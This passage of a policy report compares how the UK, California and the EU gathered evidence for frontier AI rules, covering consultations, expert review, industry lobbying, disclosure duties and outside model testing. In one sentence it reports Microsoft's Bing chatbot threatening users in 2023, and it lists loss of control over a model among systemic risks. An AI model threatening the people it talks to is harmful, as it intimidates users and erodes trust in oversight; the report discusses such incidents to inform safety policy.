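| Exercise | Open for | Questions | What officials sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2023 | 12 weeks | 33 | Opinions on proposed rules |
| AI Management Essentials, 2024–25 | 12 weeks | 16 | Opinions on a draft tool |
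| AI Growth Lab, 2025–26 | 11 weeks | 27 | Opinions on a proposal, and examples of legal obstacles |
| Data regulation, 2026 | 8 weeks | 13, in five themes, plus background | Practical experience of data law |

AI Management Essentials was a self-assessment questionnaire meant to help organisations of any size check how well they managed the AI they built or used. The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses. *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (UK government, 2025) reports that most respondents liked the idea, but many thought a single tool could not suit everyone, because small firms might not understand the technical terms or have the staff to carry out what the questions implied. Respondents suggested separate routes through the tool, depending on a firm's size and on whether it built or bought AI.

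Firms that bought AI often could not see how the supplier had trained the model, so they could not answer questions about its data or bias. A regulator would have the same problem if it asked companies that use frontier models how safe those models are.

Officials also asked about making the tool compulsory for companies that sell AI to the government. Respondents overwhelmingly thought this would encourage good practice, but most also saw a risk to competition because small firms would find it harder to comply. Some pointed out that the answers would need to be audited, since companies would be assessing themselves.

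In response to the feedback, the government gave up on a tool for everyone and planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms on using AI. Of the four exercises, this one had the clearest effect, probably because officials had shown a specific draft to the people who would have to use it.

The second exercise was a call for evidence about a proposed AI Growth Lab, which would let companies try out AI products under supervision while officials temporarily relaxed some rules. It ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. In *AI Growth Lab*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) asked whether the lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI. Respondents could choose "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect or "don't know", but not "harder". When asked how taking part might affect their organisation, they could choose from three benefits, "don't know"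 or "other". Percentages from these questions may therefore overstate support for the proposal. The open questions were fairer, since one asked about disadvantages and another asked which rules the lab should never relax.

The department also warned respondents that it could not guarantee confidentiality, because freedom-of-information law might require it to release what they sent. Those terms are reasonable for opinions about a proposal, but a developer would be unlikely to volunteer an embarrassing test result under them. An open call is therefore a poor way to collect such evidence, even when officials ask the right questions.

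The government launched a weaker version of the lab in June 2026, starting with legal services. Regulators will advise companies, but all legal requirements stay the same, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The ministry said responses to the call supported the choice of legal services. Relaxing the rules would have needed a new law, which may explain the change better than the responses do.

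Responses to the Growth Lab call also informed the third exercise, a call for evidence on data regulation that ran from 15 July to 9 September 2026. In *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies*, the UK government (2026) explained that the earlier responses had revealed problems with using personal data at large scale, such as deciding which legal basis applied. For more detail, it asked for short case studies of what organisations had done, what they had wanted to do but could not, and where they were unsure how to proceed. It also invited unpublished research and asked respondents to say when they did not know which laws applied to them.

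These questions are better than "do you agree?" because officials can check and follow up a specific account. Regulators might similarly ask frontier developers for one case where a safety test delayed a release, with the dates and the people who made the decision. But developers would still choose which case to send. This call was also about data law, and the department behind it no longer existed by October, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, so other officials will have to follow up the answers.

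### Evidence by invitation

Some organisations could comment on data law about seven months before the public call opened. In December 2025 the DMA, a trade body for marketers, told its members that the department had approached it and "a small number of trusted stakeholders" in an invitation-only exercise. Members had until 22 December to send the DMA their experiences of applying data-protection law to AI.

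The questions covered the legal basis companies used for training AI models, how they dealt with requests to delete personal data, and how they balanced using less data against making a model more accurate. Companies could also explain whether the law had led them to delay or cancel the release of a model. Nearly all these subjects came up again in the public call in July.

Consulting selected groups before designing the public questionnaire gave them lobbying access. They could help define the problem before anyone else knew that the government was looking at it, much as companies did at EPA. The DMA told its members that this was an opportunity to continue its influence, though it has an interest in advertising that influence. There are still good reasons to consult a few informed people first, since companies may be franker in private and officials can find out which questions are worth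 asking. In the public call, the UK government referred to "initial engagement" with stakeholders but did not say who they were.

The exercise sought facts about how companies operate, some of which could have concerned AI developers. But it dealt with compliance with data law, not whether frontier models were dangerous, so it did not provide safety evidence about those models either.

### What helps a small firm answer

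A small firm would have found some of these exercises much easier than others. The Growth Lab form had 13 open questions with a limit of 300 words each, so a complete answer could run to 3,900 words. The limit still helped, because busy owners could see how much was enough and large companies could not overwhelm officials with long answers. Respondents with more to say could send an email.

In the data call, officials welcomed responses that covered just one theme. A company with ten employees could describe a single problem, but it first had to read through about 60 bullet points on matters of interest, some of which cited articles of data-protection law by number. A one-page version in plain English would have taken officials little work.

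The timing was less convenient for respondents. Of the three later exercises, the data call was open through August and the other two ran over Christmas. Each had a single deadline for firms of every size. Roundtables helped a little, since speaking at a meeting takes less time than writing a submission.

Firms are also more likely to answer again if they can see what happened to their last answer. The department took more than seven months to respond to the white paper consultation and at least ten to respond on AI Management Essentials. In the second response, it clearly explained what the government would change, but did not report how many of the 65 submissions came from small firms. This makes it hard to judge whether the new guidance's intended users had asked for it.

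Size categories can also hide differences between firms. At a Commons hearing in June 2026, the MP Sarah Edwards complained that the usual category for small and medium-sized firms covers everything up to 249 employees (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In the data call, officials separated firms with fewer than 10 employees from those with 10 to 249, and in the Growth Lab call they used four size bands. These narrower bands should make it easier to see whether the smallest firms took part.

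### Trade associations as the voice of small firms

Many small firms leave consultation responses to a trade association. ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies in the UK, the EU and the US, responded to the Growth Lab call. Its five-page *Written Evidence Submitted by ACT* answers seven of the 22 policy questions. The submission's most practical point, which an official at a large department could easily miss, is that small firms would lose out if they needed to hire a specialist to write their application to join the lab.

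ACT cited its survey of more than 500 small and medium-sized technology firms, many of which reported delays in getting access to frontier models or in launching products because of uncertainty about the rules. It concluded that guidance or targeted reform would help more than new obligations. But it did not name any members or describe what had happened at one, which makes its evidence harder to assess and gave officials little to follow up.

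ACT also gave its size as 10 to 49 employees. If officials sort responses by size, they will count an international association as one small firm, although it may speak for hundreds of firms or for none in particular. ACT did not say in its submission who funds it, and none of the 27 questions was about funding. An association that relies on a large company for its income may still represent its small members well, but officials need to know who funds it to judge whose views they are reading.

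Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses gave MPs on the Business and Trade Committee a different picture of what small firms want. He told them that the government had a role in regulating large AI models at their source. He said small firms did not fully trust the models and more than a quarter worried about how to use AI securely, ethically and responsibly. He thought it would be easier to regulate a few large developers than many small ones. He also suggested a "responsible AI essentials" programme, which sounds much like the tool the government had abandoned.

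The two positions only partly conflict, because ACT was answering questions about relaxing rules and Wilson was discussing how to help small firms adopt AI. They may also reflect different members. A company that builds apps may care most about getting the newest model quickly, while a plumber who uses AI to write quotes wants the figures to be right. Officials who heard from only one association could easily mistake its members' interests for those of small firms in general. They could weigh such answers more easily if they asked each association who funds it, how many members it consulted, and what happened at one of them.

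## California's expert review of frontier AI policy, 2025

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked academics to review the evidence after he rejected a bill, whereas the UK government proposed its rules in 2023 and then asked the public for opinions.

The bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom (2024) vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement from his office, Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

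Newsom chose three people to lead the review: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They brought in 20 more scholars affiliated with the same three institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's principles for lawmakers in June 2025, without supporting or opposing any particular bill.

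### Who the experts were

Members took part as individual scholars, and the group stated that its work did not represent their institutions' positions. This protects Stanford's reputation more than it protects the review from outside influence.

Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz co-led the investment (Fortune, *Fei-Fei Li*). Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had been among the bill's most forceful opponents and later told an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Fortune, 2024). The final report lists Li under Stanford and does not mention World Labs.

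In February 2025, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already complained in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 people who wrote an earlier article on AI policy had not disclosed their ties to companies. Three of the five took part in the California review: Li, Percy Liang (senior adviser) and Ion Stoica (outside reviewer). The final report again lists only their universities.

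The 24 outside reviewers of the draft held a wide range of views. Yoshua Bengio had led an international scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI, while Arvind Narayanan had dismissed attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. None of the 24 listed a frontier developer as an employer. The working group also recommended that AI companies disclose more, which their investors probably would not want. A short statement of each member's financial interests would still have helped readers judge the advice.

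Seven months after the review ended, Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) says trustees have no financial stake in the company. The appointment is not evidence that the review was biased, but a government could avoid questions about bias by asking reviewers to wait a year or two before taking such a role.

### Three weeks for comments

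The working group's leaders planned from the start to open their draft to outsiders. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised to share it widely and said they might hold workshops. They published the draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted comments until 8 April, a quarter of the time the UK had allowed for comments on its white paper.

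The comment form was easy for a small firm to use. It had five broad questions, all optional, and required only an email address. But none of the questions asked for test results or incidents, so it mostly invited opinions and published research.

The group received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a far better balance than EPA had for its air rules. The group promised not to publish or attribute any submission. That may have made respondents more frank, but the public cannot tell whether any frontier developers responded or what they asked for.

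Some respondents published their own comments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted more detailed disclosures (CDT, 2025). *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) discusses liability, whistleblowers and which models a law should cover. *ACT Comments* (Scarpelli, 2025) is the response of ACT, the trade association that later answered the UK's Growth Lab call.

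CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology trade group praised the draft's attention to existing laws, while Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs an advocacy group, complained that the draft mainly urged California to wait and see.

The published comments make it possible to compare some requests with the final text.

| Request | Final report |
|---|---|
| CDT: write disclosure duties that can survive a free-speech challenge | Adds a passage favouring disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome |
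| CDT: encourage developers to give outside assessors access before release | Asks for details of any access testers had, but proposes no right to it |
| CDT: consider regular updates, because small changes to a model add up | Sets no schedule for developers' updates |
| Arnold and colleagues: avoid safe harbours that limit companies' liability | Clarifies that its proposed safe harbour protects outside researchers, not developers |
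| Arnold and colleagues: use training computation as a first filter | Gives similar advice, if lawmakers use computation at all |

Bommasani and colleagues also listed their changes section by section. They added evidence of risk that had appeared since March, a discussion of models that companies use only internally, and whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. This list is more helpful than the UK department's summary, but readers still cannot trace a change to a comment. The group wrote that it disagreed with many of the criticisms but mostly did not explain why. Unlike EPA, it did not risk losing a court case by leaving a significant comment unanswered.

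### What earlier industries knew

To learn how companies handle evidence of danger, Bommasani and colleagues studied moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. They compared what insiders knew at the time with what the public heard.

Tobacco is the clearest case of companies distorting evidence of harm. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies nevertheless emphasised uncertainty in public and supported organisations that called for more studies. The first US warning, in 1966, was a single cautious line on the packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception and led to a 1998 settlement that required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure alone is not enough and that companies' claims need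 independent checks, because a company can distort evidence that is already public.

Energy companies had forecasts of harm that had not yet happened. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. In 1980 an expert warned the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels.

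A regulator that asked such companies only for records of past harm would have missed their most important evidence, which was their forecasts. AI developers make forecasts too. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Regulators should therefore ask developers what they expect their next models to do.

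The early internet shows a different failure, in which the warnings were public but nobody had the job of acting on them. Researchers wrote about weak computer security in the 1970s, but officials mostly dealt with incidents one at a time. In 1988 a student's self-copying program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained after the incident because engineers had built the network around them.

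The warnings proved right in all three of these cases, so the cases cannot show how often a company's alarming research is wrong or what harm a false alarm would do. Some commenters also objected that AI companies publish much more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that the companies' motives may differ and wrote that it was too early to tell whether AI companies would keep their published commitments.

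### "Trust but verify"

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers understand their models best, so they should publish what they know under standards set by policymakers, and outsiders should then check it.

Bommasani and colleagues supported the case for mandatory disclosure with an index that scored 14 developers on what they had made public by 2024. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

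The group wanted more information about training data, safety practices, protection of model weights, testing before release and how people use the models. For outside tests, it wanted developers to disclose how much time and access the testers had, whether the company paid them and what the testers could not reveal. CDT wanted enough detail for experts to repeat the tests. It cited an independent test of OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics benchmark, whose results differed substantially from the company's own.

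Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers could disclose much more with little downside by publishing anything their competitors already know and giving more sensitive material to the government in confidence. Their argument probably holds for basic safety practices, but an official may struggle to tell what competitors know. The most useful evidence can also be the most sensitive, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's 2026 assessment.

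The group favoured checks by assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Thousands of independent researchers could find problems that a company's staff miss, but many developers' terms of service forbid such work, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group therefore supported a legal safe harbour for good-faith safety research, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in 2024.

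A safe harbour would make it easier to test released models, but it would not give assessors access to unreleased ones. They need the developer's agreement for that, which usually creates the ties the group wanted to avoid. A legal right of access would solve the problem, but the group did not recommend one.

Employees can reveal what neither disclosure nor outside testing finds. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, but a company could release a model that violates its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk. Arnold and colleagues proposed a clear reporting process or hotline, and explicit protection for people who report public danger even when the company has broken no law or policy.

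The group deliberately did not cover confidentiality agreements or enforcement, although it called both essential. That is a serious gap because contract terms can deter staff from speaking up, as British MPs heard.

### Reporting harm without too many reports

Tests before release cannot catch every problem, so Bommasani and colleagues also recommended adverse event reporting, in which companies and users tell the government about harm or malfunctions after a product is in use. Medicine, aviation and cybersecurity already have such systems. The group suggested making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Officials could then learn about dangers they had not predicted, and companies would have to file a report only when something went wrong.

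The group worried about too many reports as well as too few. Reporting systems in other fields have sometimes used such broad criteria that important reports were hard to find among trivial ones. The group therefore recommended starting with a few tightly defined harms, reviewing the reports often and widening the criteria if necessary. In the final version, it also warned that having to report to several systems causes reporting fatigue, and advised combining the systems.

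A narrow definition can exclude unexpected kinds of harm, even though finding them is one of the main reasons to have the system. Reports from users would help, but users cannot see what happens inside a developer.

Companies may also fail to report. Bommasani and colleagues cited evidence of poor compliance even with mandatory systems, such as those for vaccine reactions. US aviation offers confidentiality and limited immunity to people who report safety problems, which gives them less reason to stay silent. Someone must also read the reports, which adds to the cost of a reporting system. The group cited an estimate that the US scheme for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years.

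The group suggested that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This exemption could undermine the whole system, because reports matter most when the tests have missed something, and officials would be giving them up in return for a summary that the developer wrote.

The group advised against using the number of employees to decide which AI developers a law exempts, because companies with relatively few staff, including Anthropic and OpenAI, can build powerful models.

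### Should rules wait for evidence?

SB 1047 had divided people over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. Those who favoured waiting pointed out that no advanced AI model had caused mass casualties. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose", KQED reported. Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Officials who misjudge the risk may burden useful products without reducing the real danger.

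In the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, Bommasani, Li and 15 others made the narrower argument that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They left room for lighter measures.

Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never publicly explained why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Gradual effects on society are also harder to measure than performance on tests. And a good record can be misleading, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

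They then separated two kinds of rules. Substantive rules restrict what a company may do, for example by banning a food ingredient. Process rules require it to document or disclose something, such as nutrition facts. Because a label produces evidence, a lack of evidence is a reason to require one now, even if it may also be a reason to delay a ban. Demanding proof of harm before allowing process rules blocks one way to get that proof. The UK's conditions for legislating had the same flaw.

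Casper and colleagues proposed 15 measures to generate evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. They also argued that a duty to assess and record risks would counter the common legal advice not to put dangers in writing.

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) applied the same reasoning to safety tests, arguing that a government could require companies to analyse their models and report what they found even if current tests were worthless.

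The distinction is useful, but Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI. That may be true for a large developer registering one model, but 15 separate duties could strain a small firm and overwhelm the officials who have to read the results. An outside assessment before release can also delay a product almost as much as a substantive rule.

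Both sides supported public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so they were closer than their slogans suggested. Casper and colleagues thanked Bommasani for discussing the subject with them, and the California report cited their paper when it called for "evidence-generating policy". Even Newsom had said that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

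Neither Bommasani and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues said how much evidence would justify a costly restriction, such as blocking a model's release. Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk but did not say how much marginal risk would be enough.

### What the experts could not see

Unlike an open consultation, the California group could judge arguments on their merits instead of counting how many people agreed with them, and it could bring in relevant research that no respondent had sent. It could also update its report to reflect new events, in a way that the UK's 2023 consultation did not. After the draft appeared, the group added that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them.

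Most of the group's evidence about particular models, however, came from documents the developers had chosen to publish. The group had no power to demand missing test results, examine an unreleased model or question employees under oath. Company publications were also becoming less dependable. CDT pointed out that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new models.

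The group could at least tell lawmakers what information to demand. Later in 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. The bill put the group's recommendations into law, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

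## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike California, the European Union already had a law when its experts began their work. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI took effect a year later. They require providers, the Act's word for companies that put models on the market, to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025.

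Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, officials will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old US reporting threshold.

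### What signatories promise to hand over

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would give regulators much of the evidence that the UK and California had no power to demand. Providers normally send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules, by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires.

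The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the provider ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These terms make selective disclosure harder, but the provider still judges which results are relevant. It also doesn't have to register its tests in advance, so officials could easily fail to notice that one is missing.

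Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing ones. Such a forecast would have been among the most useful things to get from the oil industry. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the company must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries of the safety policies and model reports, and companies publish these only "as necessary".

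### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. It chose them partly for their independence, including having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). California's working group published no such condition. Yoshua Bengio, an outside reviewer of the California report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of that report, and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in 2023 for mandatory disclosure.

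Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A consultation before the drafting began drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The UK's white paper had attracted a similar number of responses, but respondents could comment only once. EU participants could read a new draft a few weeks later, see whether the chairs had listened, and object again.

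The fast schedule left participants little time to comment. They had about two weeks for the first draft and 19 days for the third. The second draft came out on 19 December, just before many offices closed for Christmas. The chairs still missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final code on 10 July.

### Two ways to take part

Every approved participant could send written comments and attend online meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The table combines the Commission's timetable with what participants told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

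| Step | Any participant | Model providers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Answer the consultation and attend the opening plenary on 30 September 2024 | Attend a workshop with the chairs on 23 October |
| After each draft | Send written comments | Discuss the draft with the chairs in a workshop |
| At working-group meetings | Submit questions beforehand, vote on other people's, or apply for a speaking slot | No further rights |
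| After the third draft | For civil society groups, one workshop of their own | Attend a fourth round of workshops |

The online meetings gave ordinary participants little chance to argue. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The AI Office normally took the ten questions with the most votes, and insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Anyone who wanted to speak about a document had to apply before seeing it.

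A provider in a workshop could presumably explain why a particular sentence would not work and answer the chairs' follow-up questions. The first workshop also took place weeks before the first draft appeared, when the chairs had not yet committed to any wording. Companies had the same kind of early access to EPA, where it lasted for years.

Some companies may have had still better access near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US firms were given one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a Commission director until he retired that year, so he may well have had good information. But the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents or named witnesses for this claim.

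### The investigation of April 2025

*Coded for Privileged Access*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory on 30 April 2025, reports its joint findings with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. The two groups interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. Its invitation list for the provider workshops reportedly included 15 US companies, almost half of those invited, so roughly 30 companies had this extra access and about 350 other organisations did not. Participants said they never received the minutes of these workshops, although the organisers had promised to share them.

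In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The others did outnumber providers by more than ten to one, but most of them shared a few crowded meetings, while providers also had separate meetings with the chairs. Google's meeting with the Commission was a form of lobbying access, although other groups may have had some too.

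The investigation is less precise than the study of EPA's air rules because the two campaign groups had no log of contacts. They could count invitations to one kind of meeting, but could not tell how much time each side got or how many of its requests succeeded.

They attributed several changes in the third draft to lobbying. The clearest case concerns large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft listed among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for making this assessment optional, and the third draft did so. The final text does not include discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

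The chairs also softened the copyright rules. Providers no longer had to check other companies' datasets for copyright problems, only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier rules would force them to prove their own compliance.

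### The consultants

The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help the AI Office run the process. Insiders told the two campaign groups that these organisations prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments.

Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would cover. Wavestone was helping French firms adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

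The two groups didn't show that anyone had altered a summary. But each draft drew hundreds of submissions, so the chairs probably relied on summaries to some extent, and a biased summary would be hard to detect unless outsiders could read the originals. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, and the other two firms did not reply.

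In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors because of their commercial interests, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they also said the Commission had not yet answered their earlier criticism.

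The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries about AI in the EU's administration, none of which concerned the consultants. She may have closed the case or declined to open one, so the list doesn't show what she decided about the complaint.

One of the three inquiries concerned the code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates it to 19 February 2026. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code seemed to excuse providers from recording some energy use that the Act requires them to record. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines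 assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, no public official is responsible for any single clause, because independent experts wrote the clauses and the Commission can only accept or reject the whole code.

### The writers' objections

Writers' groups had a direct interest in the code because AI companies had trained models on their members' books. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants so that she could find allies, but did not receive it. During meetings she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Google and Microsoft apparently already knew their allies, so they did not need the list.

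The European Writers' Council also complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council wanted providers to list every copyrighted work they had trained on, because authors cannot complain about the use of their books if they do not know about it.

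The council had lost on much of the substance, so it had a reason to criticise the procedure. Its complaints about short deadlines and missing names are still persuasive, because they don't depend on who was right about copyright. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them.

### The replies

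Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had used the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account that providers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

A better defence in the same description is that the code was meant mainly for providers, so the chairs needed to hear from them in every round. The chairs could not easily know how long an outside test of a new model takes, or whether giving testers more access would make the model easier to steal. If they got such details wrong, providers might refuse to sign the voluntary code, or sign it and fail to comply.

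But a company also has an interest in calling a costly measure infeasible, and few outsiders can contradict it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave an independent opinion that big companies could mostly manage even the second draft's most demanding requirements (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The chairs could have invited people like him to the provider workshops, or published each claim of infeasibility so that others could answer it.

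Google, Meta and Microsoft also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. This objection is fair to raise, since the code was supposed to explain the Act's duties rather than add new ones, and outsiders can check the claim against the Act.

In their closing statement, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs cited "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not mention lobbying or explain which trade-offs they had made or for whom.

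### Outside evaluation, draft by draft

Following a single safety measure through the drafts is one way to test the claim that lobbying weakened the code. Evaluation by outsiders before release is a good choice because companies had reason to resist it. The think tank interface (2025) called it "fiercely contested" in March 2025. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry bodies complained that the third draft's outside assessments were "burdensome".

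| Version | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required, but with more room for providers to exempt themselves than in the third draft |
| Third draft, March 2025 | An independent assessment of systemic risk, including tests of the model, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
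| Final text, July 2025 | Independent tests of the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The wording of the first draft comes from The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, which noted that the AI Act did not yet provide for external testing. The comparison of the second and third drafts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Overall, it found the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to opt out of outside assessment.

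The measure became narrower in some ways, not simply weaker. The first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester and allowed outsiders to review some of the company's own evidence. The third draft covered a broader assessment of risk, but the final text requires only tests of the model.

The measure became much more specific in other ways. "Sufficient" testing was open to many interpretations. Under the final text, outside evaluators should get adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The text gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. A provider that uses no outside evaluator must justify this to the AI Office.

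A provider's most capable new model will usually not qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models. To qualify, a model generally has to score no higher than an earlier one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The exemption for providers that find no suitable evaluators is easier to abuse, because the provider runs the search and chooses among the candidates. A provider that relies on it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

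The final text also protects outside research after release. Providers give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model unless it counts as similarly safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This protection resembles the safe harbour California's experts recommended, but it covers only the evaluators a provider selects.

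Whistleblower protection became weaker during drafting, while the changes to outside evaluation were mixed. The third draft committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. The final text mentions non-retaliation only as one example of what might indicate a "healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs wrote that its protections were limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

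### What the drafts can prove

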